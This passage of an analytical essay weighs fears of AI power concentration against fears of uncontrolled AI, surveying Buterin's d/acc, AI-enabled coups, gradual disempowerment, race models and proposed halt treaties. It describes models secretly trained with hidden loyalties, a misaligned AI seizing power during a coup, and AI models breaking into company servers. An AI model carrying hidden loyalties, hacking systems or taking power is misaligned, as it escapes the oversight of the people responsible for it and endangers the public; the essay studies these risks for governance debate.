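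Howard responds to the worry about misuse by arguing that most people are not malicious and would use open models to create and protect. If one person in a million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a billion users would include a thousand such people. The well-meaning majority would have a fairly good chance of stopping them in computer security, because one researcher who finds a flaw can send the fix to everyone. Its chances would be much worse against an engineered virus, because a single attacker has to succeed only once and a vaccine can take months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is sympathetic to both sides. It argues that open weights could make the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but that they also give criminals the help of AI systems that have become very good, perhaps superhuman, at hacking.

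Howard's two main claims are also in tension. If models leak so easily that nobody can contain them, a restricted model will not stay in a few hands for long. His answer seems to be that leaks reach rich and ruthless people first. This is plausible, but it is at least as good an argument for better security at AI companies as for publishing their models.

His essay also quotes a 2023 forecast that put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, to argue that lawmakers had time. That forecast now looks far too confident. Anyone arguing for open access today has to account for the possibility that very powerful systems are close.

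### A fight about power

The AI Now Institute shares Howard's worry about the big companies but almost none of his enthusiasm for AI. Its *Artificial Power* describes AI as fundamentally about concentrating power in large technology firms. Around 2012, researchers found that applying more data and computing power to existing methods gave much better results. Firms such as Google and Microsoft, which already had both, hired the researchers, came to dominate the main conferences and steered the field towards ever larger systems that only they and a few partners could afford.

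In early 2023 this seemed about to change, as newcomers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and Inflection AI attracted attention. Two years later, AI Now listed the important companies as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. This result fits poorly with Andreessen's theory, because AI developed extremely fast over those two years, with little regulation in the United States, yet the successful challengers came to rely on the incumbents.

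AI Now is also concerned with people who never chose to use AI. Banks, employers, courts and immigration officials apply automated systems to people who often cannot opt out, contest the result or see how the systems work. Open-weight models would not help them much. An employer that uses a free model to set wages has the same power over its workers as one that rents a model from OpenAI.

In 2025 AI Now also wrote that AI systems often failed at basic tasks. That judgement is now outdated, since models can break into another company's servers. But as the institute itself says, its argument about power does not depend on that judgement. If anything, a product gives its owner more power when it works.

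The AI Now Institute concludes that "this is a fight about power, not progress". Its road map calls for organizing workers, campaigning against prices and wages that companies set by algorithm, and writing policy that does not depend on the industry's goodwill. The institute also supports using antitrust law, citing the US government's successful case against Google's search monopoly.

This version of the centralization view can support a halt rather than faster development. AI Now argues that fighting "tech oligarchy" requires rejecting the industry's current path towards large-scale AI. It cites with approval a call by Indiana's Citizens Action Coalition for a moratorium on very large data centres, and local campaigns that led to pauses in data-centre construction in the Netherlands and Chile.

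AI Now and PauseAI would, however, want different conditions met before development resumed. If Anthropic found a reliable method of alignment, the main technical reason for PauseAI's treaty would disappear, but AI Now would still object because the same company would own the model. If a democratic public body instead took over the whole industry and kept building, AI Now might be fairly satisfied, while Yudkowsky and Soares would be as alarmed as before.

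AI Now's hardest problem is deciding who should impose the limits. Breaking up companies or closing data centres takes a strong state, and the institute's account of 2025 gives reasons to distrust one. The institute accuses DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group led by Elon Musk, of using AI as a pretext to dismantle public services and centralize power. That makes its preference for unions and local campaigns understandable, but a campaign that stops a data centre in one county may only move it to another.

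AI Now also proposes little to address AI that escapes everyone's control. It treats talk of existential risk mainly as a distraction from people's daily lives. Companies may well use that talk to their advantage, as Andreessen says the bootleggers do, but the risk could still be real.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin fears both AI and the people who would own it. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes and discusses long passages of the November 2023 essay in which Buterin first proposed d/acc. In one passage, Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees. He worries that similar tools would let 500 people, or a board of five, rule an entire country. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an army of robots would remove that check.

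Buterin also treats AI as a new type of mind that may overtake people. He compares a superintelligent machine under human orders to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, the adult could probably persuade the child to sign a release. He adds that civilizations that leave decisions to machines would outcompete those that insist on human control. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, finds this plausible but too quick. He notes that people still run the world chess championship, even though chess programs play far better than they do. That comparison may be weak, because nobody has asked a chess program to run anything.

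The "d" in d/acc stands for several words. "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, instead of speeding up or slowing down all of them. "Defensive" means choosing technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. "Decentralized" and "democratic" exclude defences that work only if everyone obeys a central authority.

Buterin illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring and open analysis of social media give early warning, buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that beep when they detect the virus. Clinics can make a vaccine from published instructions. No government orders a lockdown. Suppose each patient would otherwise have infected three others, the filters halve this, and 60% of patients follow advice to stay at home and infect nobody. Each patient now infects 0.6 others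 on average, so the outbreak dies out even though the other 40% ignore the advice.

This link between defence and freedom is also why Buterin thinks decentralized acceleration without defence is unstable. Mountains helped the Swiss govern themselves in small communities by making invasion hard, while on the Mongolian steppe, he has said, people had to conquer or be conquered. If developers distribute powerful technology evenly in a world where attacking is easier than defending, someone may eventually cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, someone will offer protection against one and stay in charge permanently. The even distribution ends in both cases. This is a serious problem for e/acc and for Howard, who hope to prevent tyranny by spreading power, because in Buterin's account spreading power that favours attackers makes tyranny more likely.

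Buterin also objects to leaving out the other parts. Central authorities can run defences, but he warns that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne and government-funded research may have started the pandemic. He argues that holding technology back for safety does enormous harm and that, without a totalitarian government, whoever cheats most will get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in places, with nuclear non-proliferation the main example so far. Nielsen goes further and thinks people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies even when they are profitable, as they did with asbestos and the pesticide DDT.

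Defences such as clean air and secure software benefit everyone, including those who pay nothing, so companies produce too little of them. Nielsen complains that the 2023 essay leaves this problem unsolved. In 2025 Buterin proposed several solutions, including quadratic funding, which matches donations in a way that favours projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the total. If the matching fund was large enough, a hundred people giving $1 each would earn their project $10,000, while one person giving $100 would earn only $100. Buterin concedes that this quickly becomes a popularity contest and neglects useful work that few people notice.

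He also wants liability for people who use AI and companies that deploy or develop it. More unusually, he would extend liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks, so that everyone has a reason to secure their machines. If liability proved too weak, he would accept an emergency cut in the world's computing power.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling comes from AI safety researchers, who argue that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, nobody will finish building the defences in time, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. He largely accepts this when the risk is high and time is short, but he calls the restrictions he proposes stopgaps, because he expects a laptop to be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

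The historical examples he relies on may also be misleading. People cleaned up smog and acid rain and repaired much of the damage to the ozone layer, but they had years to react after each problem appeared. One reader of his 2023 essay objected that a superintelligence might allow only one try. It also isn't always possible to pick the defensive technology, because a program that finds security flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for attackers. Who gains more may depend on who runs it first. That would favour giving new models to defenders before everyone else, which is a mild form of centralization.

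### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

In March 2026 the two men argued for more than an hour and a half in a16z crypto's podcast episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026). The setting was friendly to acceleration. Andreessen's firm produced the show, and the listing for a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) shows that Eddy Lazzarin, one of the two moderators, has also recorded an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The chapter on open source, open hardware and locally run AI lasted about eighteen minutes, and the one on whether to slow AI down about eight.

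The questions were ones that both had addressed in writing. Their essays contain these answers:

| | Guillaume Verdon | Vitalik Buterin |
|---|---|---|
| **Steering** | Society is too complex for anyone to control from above, and trying makes it worse at adapting. | People should choose which technologies to speed up, because profit alone will not choose well. |
| **Open source** | Freedom to experiment keeps competitors varied, and variety drives progress. | Open designs let outsiders check the tools they depend on, but many need public funding. |
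| **Concentrated power** | A hierarchy fails if someone corrupts the people at the top, so rival systems of government should compete. | Central authorities are often a source of danger, but a world without good defences will end up with a ruler anyway. |
| **Loss of control** | Intelligence must move beyond biology to reach the stars, and fear of successors would have stopped evolution long ago. | People could become the pets of their machines, so AI should remain a tool and later merge closely with its users. |

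Verdon's entry on open source is an inference, since his 2022 notes defend free experiment in general and do not discuss open models.

Verdon and Buterin mostly agree about concentrated power. Verdon warns about corrupted leaders, Buterin gives examples from Covid, and both use these to argue that a system with one centre has a single point of failure. They also reject a standstill, and would rather have many people experimenting than a few people planning.

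Verdon and Buterin disagree less about steering technology than they first appear to. Verdon objects to running society from the top, and paying for air filters and secure software does not do that. His criticism does apply to Buterin's proposed emergency cut in computing power, which would need an authority able to impose it. Buterin could answer that a market still moves in some direction, usually the most profitable one, even if nobody chooses it.

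Verdon and Buterin disagree most about loss of control. Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they do not mind whether intelligence runs on brains or on machines. They add that conscious intelligences would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, but support this only with a general appeal to evolution. Verdon could therefore count a future in which AI replaces people as a success, while Buterin would consider it one of the worst possible failures. More evidence about open source or monopoly would not resolve this, because the two disagree about what is worth preserving.

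### When centralization would be the whole problem

One way to test the centralization view is to imagine a world where everyone has an equal share of the most capable AI. If centralization were the whole problem, AI would pose no danger in that world. Someone who wants people to survive and stay in charge could accept that conclusion only if several things were true.

This argument requires AI systems to do what their owners intend. Otherwise, giving everyone an equal share of AI would give billions of people a system that none of them controlled. Andreessen assumes that AI systems will do what their owners intend when he calls AI a program like any other, as does Howard when he says that models only calculate numbers. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence against this assumption, at least for present methods.

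Howard's faith in the well-meaning majority also requires defence to keep up with attack in every field that AI affects, including biology. People who can protect their computers are still in danger if they can't protect themselves from airborne disease. Buterin proposed his programme because he doubts that defence will keep up by itself.

Competition would also have to leave people in charge. Even if every system were obedient and every attack failed, owners who let their AI make decisions might do better than those who decided for themselves. Companies and armies would then hand over control gradually, each for sensible reasons, without a monopolist forcing them to.

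Verdon's argument does not depend on the first and last of these conditions, because he does not require that people remain in control. AI Now does not need the thought experiment, because it mostly objects to what companies and governments already do with their AI systems.

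## Scenarios and models that test the two views

Giving everyone an equal share of AI could still end badly, and so could giving a few people AI that obeys them perfectly. Researchers have analyzed several such cases, and each poses a problem for at least one of the two views.

### AI-enabled coups

Coups often fail because soldiers and officials refuse to go along with them, the same check on power that Buterin fears losing to robot armies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe how AI could remove that obstacle:

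1. Armies, ministries and companies replace much of their staff with AI systems that are cheaper and better at the work.
2. Someone gains control over whom the systems obey. A head of state could openly order military AI that answers to one person instead of the law. An insider at an AI company could secretly train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys. Or the company's leaders could keep the best systems to themselves and set many copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons design.
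3. The group uses these systems to take power.
4. It keeps power easily, because a regime that doesn't need people's labour has little to fear from a strike or a mutiny.

People plotting a coup with AI need systems that follow orders, so better alignment can make the coup easier. This weakens the claim that it makes no difference who controls advanced AI. Someone who held only the technology view might lift a halt as soon as developers could align their systems, which could make such a coup possible. PauseAI's proposal is less open to this risk because it also requires democratic control before training resumes. The scenario does not count against a halt while it lasts, since weaker AI could not replace an army.

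The remedies draw on both views. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outside auditors could search the models for hidden loyalties. Both are technical problems closely related to alignment. Several independent bodies could also share access to the strongest systems, which people who fear centralization already want.

A coup could also turn into a loss of control. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter notes that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check, which would give a misaligned system an unusually good chance to take power itself. The commenter adds that if the AI handed the country over as instructed, that would suggest alignment was working.

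### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that, unlike a coup, needs neither a plotter nor an AI system that seeks power. It starts by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second, which matters more and is easier to overlook, is that these systems can't run without people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour for over a century.

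AI weakens the second reason. As companies hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals, firms and students stop investing in skills that AI will soon have, which speeds up the replacement of human workers. As wages shrink relative to the economy, people have less to spend and businesses have less reason to cater to them.

Similarly, a state that taxes AI profits instead of wages depends less on educated, productive citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of elites and the army and ignore nearly everybody else. Voters might try to use the state to protect their incomes, but the companies that profit from automation would have ever more money to spend on influencing politics and public opinion.

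In the milder version of the outcome, people are rich but decide very little. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming.

People could be driven out in this way even with a thousand competing AI companies and no dominant government, so the scenario counts most heavily against the centralization view. Andreessen trusts competition to prevent monopoly, but here competition drives people out. The scenario also weakens the hope that alignment would be enough, because every AI system in it might do exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

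The obvious objection is that people would still own the companies. Shareholders could live on dividends, and voters could tax the rest and share it out. The reply is that ownership and voting rights are only as good as the institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would depend on people less each year. The warning seems right, but it doesn't show that people would fail to act over what might be decades. The scenario also depends on AI improving throughout. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. A halt would interrupt that progress, so someone could support one to prevent this scenario without fearing a rogue superintelligence.

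Preventing a coup is in tension with preventing gradual disempowerment. The first requires several independent holders of AI, so that no group can overpower the others, while the second requires those holders to stop competing in ways that erode human control. Together, these requirements rule out both a monopoly and unrestricted competition, which leaves some kind of binding agreement among many parties.

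### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Wide distribution can also fail more suddenly. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. With the easy method, any capable science student could destroy a city. Governments could try to suppress the idea, but other scientists would rediscover it, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

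Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a crime, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that global output falls by more than half for over a decade.

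Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, could not be deterred by any threat of punishment. If one attacker were enough to cause a catastrophe, making people nicer would help little. Halving the group would still leave thousands, and he guesses that it would cut the overall risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%.

In Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", surveillance looks like the way to prevent a technological catastrophe. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what they are doing, and officers watch anything suspicious and can send a drone. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. If a single state's refusal to monitor its citizens could allow a catastrophe, the world would also need an authority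 able to compel that state.

The scenario damages any version of the centralization view that treats spreading powerful technology as safe in itself. But the remedy, mass surveillance, is also the tool that plotters of an AI-enabled coup would most want. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow alternatives. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its dangers. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if such a black ball exists.

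Timing makes the conditional less important than it seems. A reliable monitoring system would take years to build, and the dangerous discovery might come with little warning, so waiting for proof may mean waiting too long. But building the system without proof could create a police state to guard against a technology that never arrives.

Defence can also be distributed, as Buterin proposes in d/acc, which would remove the need to monitor every amateur biologist. Bostrom agrees that protective technologies should be developed first where possible, but warns that this approach fails if attackers still have the advantage when both sides have the best possible technology.

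The more damage one successful attack can do, the more reliable the defences must be. If 8,000 people attempted an attack and the defences stopped 999 in every 1,000, eight would succeed. Losing eight cities would be horrifying, but civilization would survive. If each of the eight instead released a virus able to kill billions, the outcome would be almost as bad as with no defences.

Institutions can be part of a distributed defence too. The Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* proposes that medical boards, insurers, universities and purchasing officers each set their own conditions for using AI, so that companies must satisfy many authorities rather than capture one. The essay concedes that this would not undo the concentration of frontier development. It also leaves to governments the security of frontier models and limits on some dangerous capabilities, which are the cases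 that worry Bostrom.

### The race to the precipice

People who fear monopoly usually want more developers. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give a reason to want fewer. In their model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe them:

- **Capability (c)** is how good a team is at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners.
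- **Safety effort (s)** runs from 0, no precautions, to 1, complete precautions.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster.

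Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if that team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. At equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own choice, the gain equals the cost:

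s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams take complete precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, a race between two teams is completely safe. If there are five teams, each chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%.

If each team knows its own capability c but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level s = c / (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Weaker teams compensate by taking more risk. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with capability 1 chooses s = 0.5 against one rival and 0.2 against four.

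If everyone knows everything, only the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up matters. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must drop to s − Δ to overtake, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. The leader therefore takes more risk when the gap is smaller.

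Averaging over the random capabilities at μ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The zero at full enmity is fragile. At μ = 1.5 it becomes 25%.

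In the top row, more teams raise the danger because each team is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, while an edge over the others is worth as much as before. In the bottom row, more teams make the race closer, and the average gap between the top two falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

Information does harm because it shows teams when taking risks would help them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rivals' can only prepare for an average race.

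Both results have exceptions. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams make the race safer. At μ = 10 and full enmity, the danger is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when both μ and enmity are low.

The model gives reason to doubt that more competitors would make AI safer. But it would also rate a single team as perfectly safe, because a team without rivals would win whatever it did and so have no reason to skimp on precautions. The payoffs count any safe AI as a success, whatever its owner then does to everyone else, so a coup by a careful monopolist would count as the best possible outcome. The model therefore shows that a race is one way for decentralization to fail, but it can't show that centralization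 is safe.

### Changing the assumptions

The 2013 model's results depend a good deal on how bad a disaster is assumed to be. In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. If it instead counted as −1, as far below losing as losing is below winning, the same derivation would double the safety that teams choose when they know nothing, and the danger for five teams at full enmity would fall from 60% to 20%.

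*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar change for two states that must either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When both fear catastrophe enough, pausing is in each state's interest whatever the other does. At lower levels of fear, each may prefer to pause only if it trusts the other to do so, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake. When both fear losing the race more than catastrophe, they race. Although two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the paper concedes that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. The states' incentives in the model depend on how dangerous governments believe superintelligence to be, so persuading governments of the danger could change those incentives.

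Companies may keep racing even when they expect to end up worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts the industry towards speed, and above a certain number, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. They race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. The model also complicates the case for restricting chips. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can reduce the danger, since some of the extra goes to safety.

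Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race with illustrative numbers. Three laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure is an input borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons are informative. The chance rises to 81% with four or five laboratories and falls to 53% with two. A common rule limiting all three laboratories' research would reduce it much further, to 6%, and stretch the period to 69 months.

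Gan also finds an exception that favours openness. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. All of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In this model, many rivals are dangerous if they are secretive but not if they are open, a distinction the centralization view often misses. The result is awkward for e/acc, however, because openness makes the race safe by removing the reason to hurry. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so part of the race would remain.

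The 2013 warning about information looks weakest once firms can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A firm that moves too far ahead of safety exposes both to disaster. The firms race when the risk is low, and either racing or restraint can last when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, restraint can last but racing cannot. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

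In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so information affects only how much risk it takes. In the later model, information also lets a firm detect when a rival breaks its word. AI companies make these choices repeatedly, so the later result applies better to them. It also gives companies a reason to disclose their internal AI models, which would make it harder to keep a secret system for a coup.

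*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants adjusted to what their opponent had just done, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A laboratory game is very different from decision-making in a company, but the result suggests that the danger may come from the runner-up as much as from the leader.

All these races also leave out pressure from regulators and customers. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first but rarely skimp on safety, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to strict approval rules and to doctors and patients who prefer proven medicines. Competition can even slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its product to learn from a rival's experience. So more developers need not mean more danger if regulators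 or customers punish carelessness before it causes a catastrophe.

### Whether attack or defence gains more

Buterin argues that spreading power is safe only where defence has the advantage. If he is right, much of the disagreement depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone's AI improves together. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin and differs by field.

AI has helped both attackers and defenders of software. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted, and patched 43 of them. This is encouraging for defenders, especially as the finalists agreed to open-source their systems. But the 11 unpatched flaws matter, because an attacker only has to find a flaw, while a defender also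 has to fix it and get everyone to install the fix.

Three months later, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an attack campaign against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few. Anthropic could detect the campaign and close the accounts, which it could not have done with an open-weight model. But OpenAI's models were also running on its own systems when they broke into Hugging Face, and central control is of little use unless someone monitors what the models are doing.

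Biology looks worse for defenders. In April 2025, Götting and colleagues published the *Virology Capabilities Test*, which asks about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%, while expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus. The same knowledge also helps people who make vaccines, though vaccines take longer to reach the public.

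Defenders have also made some progress. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft's Bruce Wittmann reported in *Science* that AI could redesign dangerous proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often missed them. The team worked with suppliers on a patch, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This defence depends on a few suppliers checking their orders, and it would weaken if everyone could print DNA at home.

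On this evidence, spreading AI is easier to defend for software than for biology. A model that helps a small company fix its code could be open while suppliers checked who could use the most dangerous biological capabilities, although a single general-purpose model may have both abilities. People who expect an engineered pandemic before a wave of automated hacking have more reason to accept central control.

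These cases all concern attacks by outsiders. People who fear centralization worry at least as much about a government or company using AI against the people who depend on it. Equal access to models would do little to protect people from a ruler who also owned the drones, the police records and the data centres.

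## Whether a halt would itself concentrate power

Somebody would have to enforce a halt. Inspectors would need access to data centres, officials would have to decide which research was too dangerous, and someone would eventually have to decide who could start building again. People who hold the centralization view fear that whoever held these powers would abuse them, or that the halt would protect the companies and countries that were ahead when it began. How far they are right depends on the details of the halt, and several groups have written detailed proposals.

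### The written designs

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Like the draft on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, the treaty caps training at 10^24 operations, but its executive council starts with two members instead of fifteen, and each has a veto.

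ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, wrote *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan to keep anyone from building it for twenty years. The physicist Anthony Aguirre made another proposal in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes Aguirre's proposal as giving up AI systems that are general, autonomous and highly capable all at once, and building "tool AI" instead.

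Other designs leave one international project running. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) combines a global cap on training compute with a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would put most frontier compute in a few secure facilities under an international organization. Buterin's *d/acc* proposes an emergency cut in computing power, the only one of these designs that would last no more than a couple of years.

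| Design | What it stops | Threshold | Who inspects | Who may continue research | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft agreement** (Scher and colleagues) | Superintelligence, large training runs, and research into better training methods and AI chips | Ban above 10^24 operations, approval needed above 10^22 | A technical body, with US and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | Anyone working on a small scale outside the restricted topics, plus approved uses such as medicine | No end date; members lift it once alignment research has a long record of success |
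| ***A Narrow Path*** | Superintelligence, for twenty years | Conditions on the systems, such as no AI that improves other AI | National institutions first, then international ones | Scientists working on AI that people can control | When that science is mature enough |
| **Keep the Future Human** (Aguirre) | AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable at once | Limits on the compute for training and for running models | Licensing authorities, partly through controls in the chips | Developers of tool AI | No fixed date |
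| **One international project** (Miotti and others) | Frontier development outside the project | A global compute cap, or limits that change over time | The international body and member states | The project itself | The project never fully stops |
| **Emergency cut** (Buterin) | 90–99% of the world's available compute | Industrial AI hardware only | Random inspections, plus three international bodies that sign permits | Anyone with the compute that remains | After one or two years |

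### Freezing the present order

Under the draft agreement, companies could keep selling the models they already had, but nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, and further training of existing models would have to stay below 10^23. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 ceiling by mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about thirty had used more than 10^25. The agreement would protect the owners of those thirty from new competitors, because a new company would be limited to less than a tenth of the training compute and could not close the gap by spending more.

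However, the halt would keep those owners from getting further ahead. Jeremy Howard worried that better AI helps its owners build better AI, and a halt would interrupt that process. Many of the large models already have open weights, and the drafters accept that nobody can stop people from using them. The effect on small companies depends on whether they could otherwise catch up. If newcomers can do so as cheaply as DeepSeek did, the halt protects the incumbents, but if leads tend to grow, it protects everyone else. Governments could make the incumbents sell access on equal terms, but the draft agreement contains no such rule.

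The freeze would be harsher between countries. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. Even sales between members of the machines that make AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China. The drafters reasonably fear that a country might join, build factories and then leave, but the rule would turn those two countries' present lead into a legal privilege. Other members could only recommend changes to the treaty. The council could admit more countries but would not have to.

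A halt with loopholes could change who leads AI development for the worse. *We're Not Ready* warns that if the rules had so many loopholes that they worked as an honour system, cautious people might leave AI development while less cautious people raced ahead. A ban only on large training runs could also end in an overhang, the burst of progress that Barnett and Bostrom warn about. The companies with the most chips would probably gain most from that burst.

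### Costs for small developers

Rules also cost money to follow, and large companies can afford this more easily than small ones. How much this favours large firms in practice is an empirical question. The usual remedy is to use a compute threshold to exempt small developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) defends this approach because a model's performance tends to rise with its training compute, occasionally in surprising leaps. Regulators can therefore use compute to identify the models most likely to be dangerous and exempt the rest.

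California's SB-1047 bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, or more than $10 million to adapt from an existing model. Many critics called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the limit. He objected in *d/acc* that such limits go out of date. DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen far below the bill's limit, and newer models such as OpenAI's o1 do more of their computing while answering questions, which a limit on training cost doesn't count.

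A threshold that keeps up with the technology therefore has to fall, and a lower threshold covers smaller developers. The draft agreement starts with a low one, covering any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips, which MIRI compares to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Those chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations. For any larger computation, a developer would have to hand over all its training code and data and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Google could manage that, but a university group might well drop the project. Exemptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars would help some small developers, but only those whose work officials already considered safe.

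Compliance costs matter less under a halt than under a licensing scheme. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would permit development above a compute threshold if the developer passed audits of its models, information security and internal governance. A company that could afford the audits could build models its poorer rivals couldn't. Under a halt, nobody could buy that right, so small developers would lose less relative to large ones, even if they faced more paperwork for the modest projects that remained legal.

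### Watching chips and researchers

Under the draft agreement, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit and bring it into a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors, cameras and power measurements would confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Nuclear sites already have some of these checks, though there are fewer such sites and they are easier to spot.

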